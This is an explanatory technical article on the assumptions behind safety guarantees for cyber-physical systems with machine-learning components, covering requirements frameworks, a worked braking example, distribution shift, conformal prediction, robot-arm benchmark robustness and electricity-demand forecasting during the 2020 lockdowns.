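# Assumptions in engineering cyber-physical systems with machine-learning components, and which of them break in practice

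## What an assumption is in a system that joins machine learning to physical control

In a cyber-physical system, software senses a physical process, decides how to respond and acts on the process, in a continuous loop. Examples include cars with automated driving, drones, surgical robots, power grids and medical pumps. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, divides the loop into five layers. Perception collects data through sensors, communication moves the data between parts, computation uses the data to estimate the current state, control picks a response, and actuation carries it out.

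A quadcopter holding a height of 10 metres is a simple example of a control loop. A barometer gives a noisy reading of the height, software filters the reading and compares it with 10 metres, and the controller raises or lowers the throttle. The drone then moves, which changes the next reading. Engineers call this closed-loop operation because the system's actions affect its next inputs. Errors are hard to contain in such a loop, since a wrong height becomes a wrong thrust within moments, then a wrong position, which is the starting point for the next calculation.

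Engineers now build many of these layers by machine learning. A learned component is a part of the system that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules. For example, a training algorithm adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels that people have attached to a large collection of images, so nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, describes a typical autonomous vehicle in which the perception part alone contains eight separate computer-vision components for different sensors and tasks. Their outputs go to modules, which may also be learned, that fuse the data and work out the vehicle's position. Engineers can use machine learning, conventional methods or a mixture for planning and control. "A system with machine learning" may therefore mean a car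 with one learned camera module feeding ordinary brakes, or a car in which nearly every layer is learned.

### A component without a written specification

Conventional safety engineering relies on documents. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, derive safety requirements, write a specification for every component, and verify each component against its specification. A reviewer can look up what the software of a pressure valve should do at 9 bar.

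The specification of a learned component is a set of training examples, according to the National Academies. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser range measurements. The component's behavior between examples depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training inputs should produce an output between their two labels. Some learning methods have trouble meeting even this condition.

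Examples can also fit a rule that nobody wanted. The same report mentions a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background. On the training photographs, checking for snow presumably gave nearly the same answers as checking for a bear. Those photographs were the classifier's only specification, and it did well by them.

For vision, it is unclear how engineers could write the missing specification. A formal definition of "there is a car in this image" would have to be a condition on a huge number of pixel values, and no one has a usable one. Mathematical proofs about vision networks cover narrow properties, such as resistance to small changes in the pixels, and the methods do not scale to large networks. That leaves testing, which can only sample the component's behaviour. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, pointed out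 that the sample is likely to be thin for a physical system, because the space of possible outcomes is too large for training data to achieve even mild coverage. In regions without data, the component's behaviour depends entirely on its inductive bias, the preferences that come with the chosen type of model.

Safety requirements for the whole system are also rarely written as complete formal specifications, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). They are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports, expert knowledge and unstated expectations. An engineer who wants to argue that the system is safe must therefore rely on assumptions in place of a complete specification.

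### Guarantees, assumptions and the step from model to world

Engineers who prove things about control systems use "guarantee" to mean a property, such as never hitting an obstacle, that an analysis shows to hold under stated assumptions. The analysis may be a theorem or a computer search through all the states a model can reach. Either way, the result is about a model rather than the actual car on the road. An assumption is a condition that can be true or false and must be true for a guarantee about the model to apply to the deployed system.

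Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give this connection an exact form. They describe a situation by four things: the real system *w*, the environment *e* in which it operates, the model *m* that the engineers analysed, and the material *x* that they gathered beforehand, such as training data, calibration logs or a trained network. Write Ĝ for the guarantee about the model, G for the corresponding guarantee about the real system, A for the assumption, and read the sign ⊨ as "satisfies". Then

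(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and ((w, e, m, x) ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

If the model and its data satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system in its real environment satisfies the operational guarantee. The assumption is the only term that involves all four of the model, data, system and environment. One example is the assumption of no distribution shift, which means that the data a component meets in operation have the same statistics as the data used to build it. Stating this assumption requires the old data *x*, the model *m* fitted to them, and the inputs that the system *w* now receives from its environment *e*.

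By this definition, an assumption must be both satisfiable and falsifiable. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify because no observation would count against it, and Li and colleagues excluded such statements from their data. If an assumption is false, the operational guarantee may still hold, but the formula gives no reason to believe it. A car whose designers were wrong about the road surface may still stop in time, day after day. An accident-free record is therefore weaker evidence for the assumptions than it looks, because the system may have been lucky or may have had a margin that nobody calculated.

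Requirements engineers reached a similar rule three decades ago. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out a framework, published in 1997 as "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", in which a specification together with knowledge about the surrounding world must entail the requirement. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes it as

E, S ⊢ R

Here R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification of the machine, which may mention only what the machine can sense or switch. E describes what is true of the environment regardless of what the machine does, and ⊢ means that R follows from E and S without further knowledge of the environment. On this view, Zave writes, the environment "is the only thing" for requirements.

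Jackson's example is a lift. The customer requires the car to stop at the floor, but the software can only switch a motor and read a sensor. Two facts about the equipment connect these actions to the car's position. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car runs on for another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the specification is "switch the motor off when the sensor turns on", a rising car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which satisfies the requirement. If wear lets the car run on for 10 inches instead, it stops 1.75 inches above the floor, although the software has still met its specification.

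Jackson's E corresponds to the assumption A, and his R to the operational guarantee G. Jackson reasons from the world to the machine, while Li and colleagues reason from a finished proof to the world. They also differ in how confident they are in their assumptions. Jackson defines E as what "we know to be true", although he grants that failed predictions can make it false. *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's review of Jackson's work, divides E into three categories. Domain properties hold because of natural laws. Domain hypotheses are descriptions that may fail, such as that nobody uses the handbrake below −50°. Expectations describe what people and devices ought to do but the software cannot make them do, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator.

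Assumptions of this sort are easiest to overlook when they seem too obvious to write down. An implicit assumption is one that a design depends on although nobody has written it down. Van Lamsweerde's running example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver doesn't intend to move.

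In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a strong tailwind and failed to stop on the runway. A crew member and a passenger died. According to an account hosted by the University of Bielefeld, the wheel brakes would act only once the main wheels had spun up to 80% of a computed reference speed, and the tyres aquaplaned on the flooded runway and did not reach that speed in time. The touchdown was also so light that the left landing gear did not compress, which delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers by about nine seconds. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the designers may have implicitly and wrongly assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. The control logic contained no learned component, so machine learning did not create the problem.

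Fu, Guo and colleagues attribute several US medical device recalls to implicit assumptions about the physical environment in *Modeling and Integrating Physical Environment Assumptions in Medical Cyber-Physical System Design*. *UACFinder* (2020) identifies violations of unspecified assumptions as a major cause of recalls that stem from software failures. According to the paper, these assumptions go unspecified because domain experts take most of them for granted and writing them all out is tedious.

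Assumptions are harder to find in a learned component than in hand-written code. An engineer can find the line in hand-written braking logic that compares wheel speed with a threshold and ask when that comparison would mislead, but a trained network has no such line. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) restate Zave and Jackson's rule for learned systems and find problems with two of its three terms: the specification S is incomplete because behaviour comes from data, and the assumptions about the world are often implicit in what the data happens to contain.

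### A car that brakes for obstacles

A simple car makes the formula concrete. It travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A learned detector processes camera images and reports obstacles from a distance of 30 m. A conventional controller applies the brakes fully as soon as a report arrives. Between report and braking 0.5 s pass, and on a dry road the car then slows at 6 m/s². With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the distance the car needs is

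v·t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m

Since 26.25 is less than 30, the car stops with 3.75 m to spare. This is a correct proof about an equation, so nothing that happens on a road can refute it.

In the transfer formula, the equation is the model *m*. The engineers took the 30 m figure from recorded drives, which belong to *x*. The abstract guarantee is that the modelled car stops short of the modelled obstacle. Whether an actual car *w* on an actual road *e* does so depends on the assumption, which here is a set of conditions on the brakes, the delay, the road and the detector. The table shows how the result changes when some of these conditions fail.

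| Situation | Distance needed | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, correct range | 26.25 m | 30 m | Stops 3.75 m short |
| Wet road, deceleration 4 m/s² | about 35.6 m | 30 m | Hits the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s |
| Dry road, range overestimated by 4 m | 26.25 m | 26 m | Hits the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s |
| Deceleration 5.5 m/s², range overestimated by 2.5 m | about 27.95 m | 27.5 m | Hits the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s |

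On the wet road, the detector works perfectly and only the physical environment differs from the description. In the next row, the road is as described, but the detector reports 30 m when the true distance is 26 m, so braking begins 4 m late. If the other values are as stated, the proof holds for any deceleration above 5 m/s², and likewise for any overestimate below 3.75 m. In the last row, the deceleration is 5.5 m/s² and the overestimate is 2.5 m. Each is within its own limit, but together they cause a collision because both use up the same 3.75 m of margin. Engineers who check assumptions one at a time can therefore pass every one and still be wrong about whether the car will stop in time.

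Khan and colleagues note that developers of autonomous vehicles may use idealised friction values early in design, when they lack better information. This is reasonable as long as someone remembers that the values are idealised.

The older rule does not fit the learned detector neatly. If the detector were written by hand, "reports every obstacle at 30 m" would be part of the specification S, and engineers would verify the code against it. For a learned detector, the same sentence summarizes how the component performed on certain recordings, and whether it holds on the next road is an open empirical question. In effect it has become an assumption, which the makers can only check or hope is true, instead of part of the specification, which they are responsible for making true.

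### Requirements, faults, bugs and failed assumptions

When a system of this kind crashes, people tend to blame a bug, often wrongly. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a Crazyflie, a very small open-source drone, whose mission was to fly through an apartment by following the walls. The drone had to stay at least 200 mm from the wall. The designers assumed, among other things, that its estimate of its position relative to the wall would stay accurate enough to maintain that distance.

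The drone kept colliding with the wall. In one incident, the localisation system estimated the distance at 210 mm when it was actually 190 mm. Because the estimate was above the 200 mm minimum, the controller held its course, as designed. In the execution traces, collisions occurred whenever the estimated distance was far from the true one. The developers found no fault in the implementation.

The drone case shows the differences between a requirement, an assumption, a bug and a fault. "Stay 200 mm from the wall" is a requirement, something the makers want the system to do. "The distance estimate is accurate enough" is an assumption, something they take to be true. A bug is a departure of the program from its specification, as when a programmer types 20 for 200. A fault is a component failing to work normally, such as a motor that seizes. The drone hit the wall without a bug or a fault, so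 correcting the code would not have helped. Instead, the controller has to allow for error in the estimate. If the estimate can be off by 20 mm, the controller has to hold a reading of at least 220 mm. Di Placido and colleagues, who also propose a pipeline for turning failed assumptions into reusable design knowledge, recommend this sort of uncertainty interval. They use the drone as a motivating example, so it illustrates the distinction but isn't evidence of how common such failures are.

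With learned components, it is harder to tell whether a failure comes from an assumption, a requirement or the implementation. If a detector misses a child, it is unclear whether that is a bug, because the network has not violated any written rule. Bennaceur and colleagues built such a case in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a learned pedestrian detector in front of a conventional braking controller. They trained the detector on a standard collection of everyday photographs. It consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable. The repair depends on how the failure is explained. In their analysis, such a failure can mean that the assumptions about the world are incomplete, that the requirement is unclear or unrealistic, or that the implementation does not do what the requirement needs.

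The team tried several repairs. A larger network raised average precision from 0.47 to 0.55 but took 7.22 ms per image instead of 5.62 ms, and the team blamed the added delay for late braking at short distances. At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels about 2.4 cm in the extra 1.6 ms, so the delay on a single image could matter only where almost no margin remained. Further training on 1,000 labelled images of children cut collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather, whereas training on only 50 examples of failures had almost no effect. Another repair left the network unchanged but made the controller begin braking gently at 30% confidence and brake fully above 85%. This reduced collisions with children from all runs to 2 of 25.

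These experiments are small, with as few as five runs per type of pedestrian in fog, and the images for the extra training came from the same simulator as the tests, so they give little basis for predictions about real streets. They do show that the same failure can be addressed by changing the network, the controller or the stated conditions. The team also changed the stated conditions, writing explicit visibility limits into the operational design domain, which is the written description of the conditions in which the makers intend the system to operate, such as road types, weather and speeds. A narrower description can make the argument valid again without any change to the car, but it improves safety only if the car then stays out of the fog.

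### What researchers state and what they leave out

Li and colleagues studied how often research that proves guarantees about cyber-physical systems states its assumptions. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, the study of checks and recovery mechanisms that act during operation. They read each paper for guarantees, the assumptions behind them, and any statement of what happens when an assumption fails. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume". They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

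They then labelled every assumption with one or more of 14 tags and grouped the tags into four categories. They had developed the tags from a pilot batch and refined them until new cases fitted. Because an assumption can have several tags, the shares below are of the 637 tag assignments, not the 423 assumptions.

| Category | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model simplifies the system, whether it is valid, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
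| External constraints | Environment, other agents, human behaviour, faults, outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Dynamics, limits of actuators, starting conditions, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

The last row is striking because safety in a closed loop depends on what the system can sense. Safety is the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of guarantee tags, yet sensing and perception together account for fewer than one tag in eleven. Perception assumptions even make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of performance or feasibility (the existence of a workable plan). Li and colleagues infer that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. One paper they cite, on missing measurements, instead makes its sensing assumption explicit. It proves safety only if the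 number of lost readings in every window of a fixed length stays below a fixed bound, which an engineer can test on a real sensor.

Assumptions about neural networks are even rarer. Within the modelling category, the tags for the regularity and architecture of networks together account for about 4%, compared with 35.5% for system simplification and 14.3% for model validity. When authors do state an assumption about the network, it is typically a property they can impose in training, such as a bound on how fast the output may change when the input changes. Most treat the network as another smooth function in the model. When a guarantee made this way fails in practice, it is hard to tell whether the network caused the failure, because nobody specified what the network had to do.

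These numbers call for caution. Tagging is a matter of judgement, and the research team double-coded only 10–20% of the material. They concede that the broad tag for simplification may have absorbed assumptions that belonged under sensing, perception or neural networks, which would make those look rarer than they are. The search favoured papers with explicit guarantees, so it probably over-represents modelling and verification. The survey also left out interaction with humans, real-time scheduling and security, which partly explains why it found almost no assumptions about human behaviour. Above all, the survey covers research papers, which have page limits, and it cannot show whether a manufacturer's internal files state sensing limits in detail.

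### The safety argument as six premises

Engineers argue that a system is safe in a safety case, a structured document that supports every claim with evidence and reasoning. For the braking car, and for most systems that use a learned component for physical control, the argument needs six premises.

1. **The inputs in operation resemble the training data.** The detector's range of 30 m comes from recorded drives. It carries over to the next drive only if the new images have similar statistics.
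2. **The environment fits a fixed description.** The road allows the deceleration in the calculation, obstacles behave as the model has them behave, and the car stays within its operational design domain.
3. **Learned perception errs like an ordinary sensor.** Errors in the range stay within a known bound, and a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next one much more likely.
4. **Sound components make a sound system, and updates keep it so.** A detector and a controller that each pass their own checks also work when joined, and they still do after engineers retrain the network.
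5. **Tests and simulations predict behaviour in operation.** A car that stops in the simulator and on the test track will stop on the street.
6. **A monitor, a safe stop or a person will catch the failure.** If one of the other premises turns out false, something notices in time and takes over.

The premises depend on one another. Test results support the claim about the detector only if the test images resemble those of the street, so premise 5 partly presupposes premise 1. The same is true of the safety net in premise 6. A car might use computer vision to check for fog and refuse to drive in it, but the National Academies warn that such a check makes errors of its own when it relies on a learned component. They add that the check, like detectors for novel objects, is valid only if the training data already vary in all the important ways in which unfamiliar inputs will later differ, and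 that engineers cannot confirm this before deployment.

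## The assumption that inputs in operation resemble the training data

The braking car's 30 m detection range depends on the first of the six premises. Engineers fit the component to training data and measure its errors on separate calibration data. After release, the component processes operating data. Each of these three collections consists of pairs (X, Y), where X is an input, such as a camera image, and Y is the quantity that the component should work out from it, such as the distance to an obstacle. The premise is that every pair in all three collections is drawn independently from one probability distribution P.

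### Independence and exchangeability

Draws are independent if knowing one does not help to predict another. Many proofs need only a weaker condition, exchangeability, meaning that any reordering of the data is as probable as the original order. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws can be dependent. For example, the barometer of a drone standing on a bench may have an unknown fixed offset and add fresh random noise to every reading. A high first reading suggests a positive offset, so the second reading will probably be high too, which makes the readings dependent. They are still exchangeable because every order is equally likely.

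Readings from a drone in flight are neither independent nor exchangeable. They are not independent because a drone at 10 m is still near 10 m a tenth of a second later. They are not exchangeable because a shuffled log would describe a flight that no drone could make. Both conditions fail even if every flight has the same statistics as the last, so the problem can occur without distribution shift.

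Dependence between examples makes a large data set less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a car's camera takes 30 images a second, and the detector's errors in neighbouring images have a correlation ρ of 0.99, which falls geometrically as the images get further apart. The average error over *n* images is then about as precise as an average over *n*(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent images. Ten thousand images, or five and a half minutes of driving, are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. Engineers can often restore exchangeability by treating a whole drive as one example, but a fleet with millions of images may then have only a few thousand examples.

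### Three kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) can change in several ways, and the repair depends on which part has changed.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a car's model for estimating distance from camera images may be trained on summer drives and then used in low winter sun. The images look different, but a given image still corresponds to the same distance. If the training data include some winter images, engineers can give those more weight, and they can calculate the weights without labelling the new images.

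Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose a vibration monitor detects 95% of cracked bearings and raises a false alarm for 2% of sound ones. On a test bench where one bearing in ten is cracked, about 84% of the alarms are correct. In a plant where one bearing in a thousand is cracked, fewer than 5% are correct, although cracked bearings vibrate exactly as they did on the bench.

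Concept shift is a change in the relation P(Y | X) itself. A drone that has picked up a parcel climbs more slowly at the same throttle, so a model trained on unloaded flights predicts the wrong climb rate from an ordinary input. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag this input, so engineers need new measurements of the outcome to notice the change.

### What the assumption makes provable

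Conformal prediction is the clearest example of what engineers gain from exchangeability. The method, set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005), adds an error margin to any predictor's output and guarantees how often the margin will be wide enough to include the true value. The simplest version works as follows for the car's distance estimates.

1. Train the detector and then freeze it.
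2. Take one image from each of 99 further drives and record the absolute error of the distance estimate.
3. Sort the errors. For a target of 95%, so that the permitted miss rate α is 0.05, pick the error with rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95. Suppose it is 2.1 m.
4. For a new image with an estimate of *r* metres, report the interval *r* ± 2.1 m.

If the new error is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so it has a 95% probability of falling among the lowest 95. In that case it is no larger than 2.1 m, and the interval contains the true distance. This argument holds regardless of how the network works or how its errors are distributed, but a poor detector gets a wide interval. An interval of 2.1 m would be useful to the car's designers, since the braking car can tolerate an overestimate of up to 3.75 m on a dry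 road.

The guarantee is only an average over situations, so the interval could hold 98% of the time by day and 60% at dusk if dusk makes up 8% of the drives. Stricter targets need much more data, and a target of 99.99% takes at least 9,999 exchangeable examples. The guarantee also covers one prediction rather than every prediction in a drive. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) address this by using whole runs as examples. They set the threshold of a robot arm's failure alarm from the highest alarm score in each of 50 successful runs on familiar scenes. That can limit false alarms on further runs of the same kind. They also test the alarm on altered scenes, where its accuracy is an experimental result without a guarantee.

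The loss under distribution shift can also be calculated. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event. "The interval contains the true distance" is such an event. If its probability is at least 0.95 under the calibration distribution P, and the operating distribution Q lies at a distance of 0.2 from P, then

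Q(interval contains the truth) ≥ 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75

The car's interval may now miss one time in four instead of one time in twenty. The distance is at most 0.2 if, for instance, four-fifths of the drives are as before and one-fifth take place in fog that the calibration drives never included. In that case coverage is at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%, even if the detector is wrong every time in the fog. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani prove a more general bound in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2023), which also applies to data that drift gradually.

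In practice, engineers cannot determine the 0.2, because they cannot measure the distance to a distribution they have not yet sampled. In an earlier paper on covariate shift (2019), the same four statisticians restored the full guarantee by weighting the calibration examples, but the weights require the ratio of new to old input frequencies. Weighting also cannot correct for fog if the old data contain none.

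### Robot arms in altered scenes

The theory gives a lower bound on performance under shift, and experiments with robot arms show how far performance falls. Most of them use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. The robot's controller is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Researchers train it on about 50 human demonstrations per task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions. The assumption is close to true in that test, and good models succeed more than 90% of the time.

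Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing one of seven factors at a time. The table gives success rates for three of them.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
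| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, which is fair for turning the camera by 2° to 10° but less so for doubling its distance. A person would still find the bowl in either picture.

Some of the better scores are misleading. Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm, so the team tried removing it, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. The model had apparently learned to ignore the words because each training scene was enough to identify the task. The team also applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 trials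 for each combination. Two changes together did more harm than they would have if their effects were independent. The same was true of weaker braking and a range error in the braking car.

Zhou and colleagues designed *LIBERO-PRO* independently and concentrated on memorisation. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing named in the instruction, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. When they swapped the positions of objects, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time on one group of tasks, while the newer model π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) later measured how π0.5 performs as an object is moved farther from its usual place, with 200 attempts at each distance. The success rate fell from 100% at the usual place to 91% at 7 cm along one axis of the table, 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm and 11% at 28 cm. The benchmark goes up to 35 cm,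 but at that distance the object is out of reach in five of the ten tasks, so some of the recorded failures do not measure the policy's ability.

More recent models do much better, though the gap remains. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ABot-M0 on the standard demonstrations only. It succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 standard attempts (96.75%) and in 8,027 of the 10,030 altered variants in LIBERO-Plus (80.03%). Success was again lowest when the robot's starting pose (60.77%) or the camera position (65.67%) changed, and it stayed above 94% when the lighting or background changed. A plausible reason is that new lighting leaves every object at the same place in the image, whereas moving the camera changes how the robot must move to reach an object that appears at a given place.

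This ranking does not hold for every model. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes one with the opposite pattern, which scores 77.2% under camera changes but only 53.5% under new lighting and 55.6% with new backgrounds. Its developers suspect that it relies on geometry and motion and has overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a shift one model copes with will be harmless to another.

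The theoretical bound gives no guarantee here, because the altered scenes almost never occur in the standard test and the total variation distance between the two sets of scenes is therefore close to 1. ABot-M0 still succeeded in 80% of its attempts, so a system can perform well without the guarantee, but only a test can show how well. The 80% does not predict the success rate in a real kitchen, since each variant had one attempt and the variants were not chosen to match how often such changes occur in homes.

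### Whether larger models and more varied training remove the problem

The evidence links these failures to narrow training much more strongly than to small model size, though many robotics researchers would attribute them to both.

Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 with language backbones of different sizes, using the same training recipe, and tested it on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. Average success rose from 80.63% with 0.8 billion parameters to 85.50% with 4 billion, then fell to 83.83% with 9 billion. Each figure comes from one training run, so the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that an even larger backbone would close the gap. Singh and Kanjilal's model, which has 0.21 billion parameters, outperforms the 3.3-billion-parameter π0.5 when objects move.

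More varied training data helps a great deal. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with altered scenes and continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. However, it scored only 30.3% when the starting pose changed.

*ZERITH V2.5* (Han, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for broad variety in training data. The team trained a model first on 10,000 hours of recordings from real robots, which were not collected to match the benchmark, and then on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. The next table compares this model with a version trained without the robot recordings and with three others: ABot-M0 and the models from *Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues,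 2026). Test protocols differ somewhat between the teams.

| Model | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| ZERITH V2.5 without robot recordings | 94.70% | 57.21% |
| Dynin-Robotics | 98.1% | 73.0% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.75% | 80.03% |
| NEO-VLA (Fan and colleagues' model) | 97.4% | 89.7% |
| ZERITH V2.5 with robot recordings | 98.95% | 93.70% |

The robot recordings added about 4 points on the standard test and more than 36 on the altered scenes, so a test that resembles the training data barely showed the difference between the two versions. The training method matters as well as the amount of data. With the demonstrations and the number of training updates fixed, Han and colleagues gained 17 to 19 points on LIBERO-Plus by training the model to predict video of the target tasks before adding actions.

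By late 2026, the best models could handle the seven changes that made the 2025 models fail, but this robustness may not extend to other changes. NEO-VLA had nearly 10,000 hours of robot data in its main training corpus and scored 94.5% under camera changes. On LIBERO-PRO, it scored 98.0% when the instruction was reworded, but only 3.0% when objects changed places and 6.3% when the task changed. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another model: 93.00% for wording, 18.05% for position and 21.45% for the task. One likely explanation is that the final round of training uses demonstrations in which every object is in its usual place, so a model can learn those places again regardless of its earlier training.

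Singh and Kanjilal tried to remove that regularity. They rearranged the demonstrations by computer, putting objects and fixtures at random positions and angles, and kept about 132,600 new trajectories that completed the task in simulation. They also gave their small model an explicit list of detected objects with their positions. On the position and task changes of LIBERO-PRO, their model averages 0.55, against 0.11 for π0.5. Part of that gap may come from scoring, because some test programs give the model being tested the old instruction but check for the new goal. With the correct instruction, π0.5 appears to reach about 0.26 on task changes instead of 0.01, which is still below the small model's 0.52.

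To test whether their policy used the object positions, Singh and Kanjilal swapped the entries in the object list while leaving the camera images unchanged. Success in the ordinary layout fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was not replaying a memorised path. They had not varied colours or textures, and the policy succeeded in only 45% of attempts at long tasks with altered objects.

The same thing happens with cameras. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), unfamiliar camera positions lowered the score of π0.5 by 16.00 percentage points and that of a model designed for variable cameras by 0.81. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 96.2% under changes of starting pose, which had been the hardest factor for most models, but viewpoint shifts and large rearrangements remain unsolved, according to the paper. *ZimaBlue* (2026) improves from 86.7% to 92.0% on LIBERO-Plus after training on altered scenes from the benchmark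 itself. These gains are real, but they largely concern factors that someone had anticipated.

General knowledge may help robots handle scenes that differ from their training data. Fan and colleagues found that NEO-VLA, when trained on robot actions alone, had a 10.7% success rate after being moved from clean to randomised RoboTwin scenes. Mixing ordinary image-and-text data into the training raised the rate to 69.4%. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) lists a system in which Claude Opus 4.7, a large general-purpose model, directs a robot policy and averages 82.4% on LIBERO-PRO. A planner that can look at the scene and choose what to attempt does not depend on the demonstrated layout the way a trained policy does.

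Varied training widens the distribution for which the assumption is true, but engineers still depend on the assumption and have to find out where that distribution ends. Benchmarks are of limited help because developers start to train on them. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) therefore reserves 335 altered instances, based on eight held-out tasks, for evaluation and offers 1,313 others for training. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from simulation. Fan and colleagues tested NEO-VLA on a real robot, with 20 attempts at each of three tasks and half of the attempts outside the training conditions. It succeeded in 12, 17 and 13 of them. These results are encouraging, but 20 attempts per task are far too few to establish a failure rate.

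### Electricity demand during the 2020 lockdowns

Grid operators must keep generation equal to consumption, so they forecast the next day's demand, usually from the calendar, the weather and recent consumption. In March 2020, the conditions outside the forecasting models changed within days as governments closed offices, shops and factories. The International Energy Agency reported in its *Global Energy Review 2020* that full lockdowns cut electricity demand by 20% or more in several countries, and that for weeks the daily pattern of demand resembled that of a Sunday.

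This was mainly a concept shift. Inputs such as a mild Tuesday in March were familiar, but the lockdown had changed the demand that went with them. More historical data would not have helped, because no earlier year contained a lockdown.

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) used a Kalman filter, an algorithm that corrects a model's coefficients a little after every observed error. Italy had locked down about a week before France, so they also used the change in Italian demand to anticipate the change in France. Finally, they combined several forecasts. The adapted models had much smaller errors than the conventional ones.

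Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used data on how much people were moving about as an additional input. This input distinguishes a Tuesday under lockdown from an ordinary Tuesday, which makes the relation between inputs and demand more stable. They pooled data from several regions because each had only a few weeks of relevant records, and reported a more than threefold improvement over conventional methods.

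Conformal intervals can adapt in the same spirit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted miss rate after each prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the miss rate the operator wants, γ is a small step size, and err(t) is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it contained it. With α = 0.05, each miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.95γ, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.05γ. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every 19 hits. In the long run, the share of misses therefore approaches 5% however the data change, so the method does not need to assume exchangeability.

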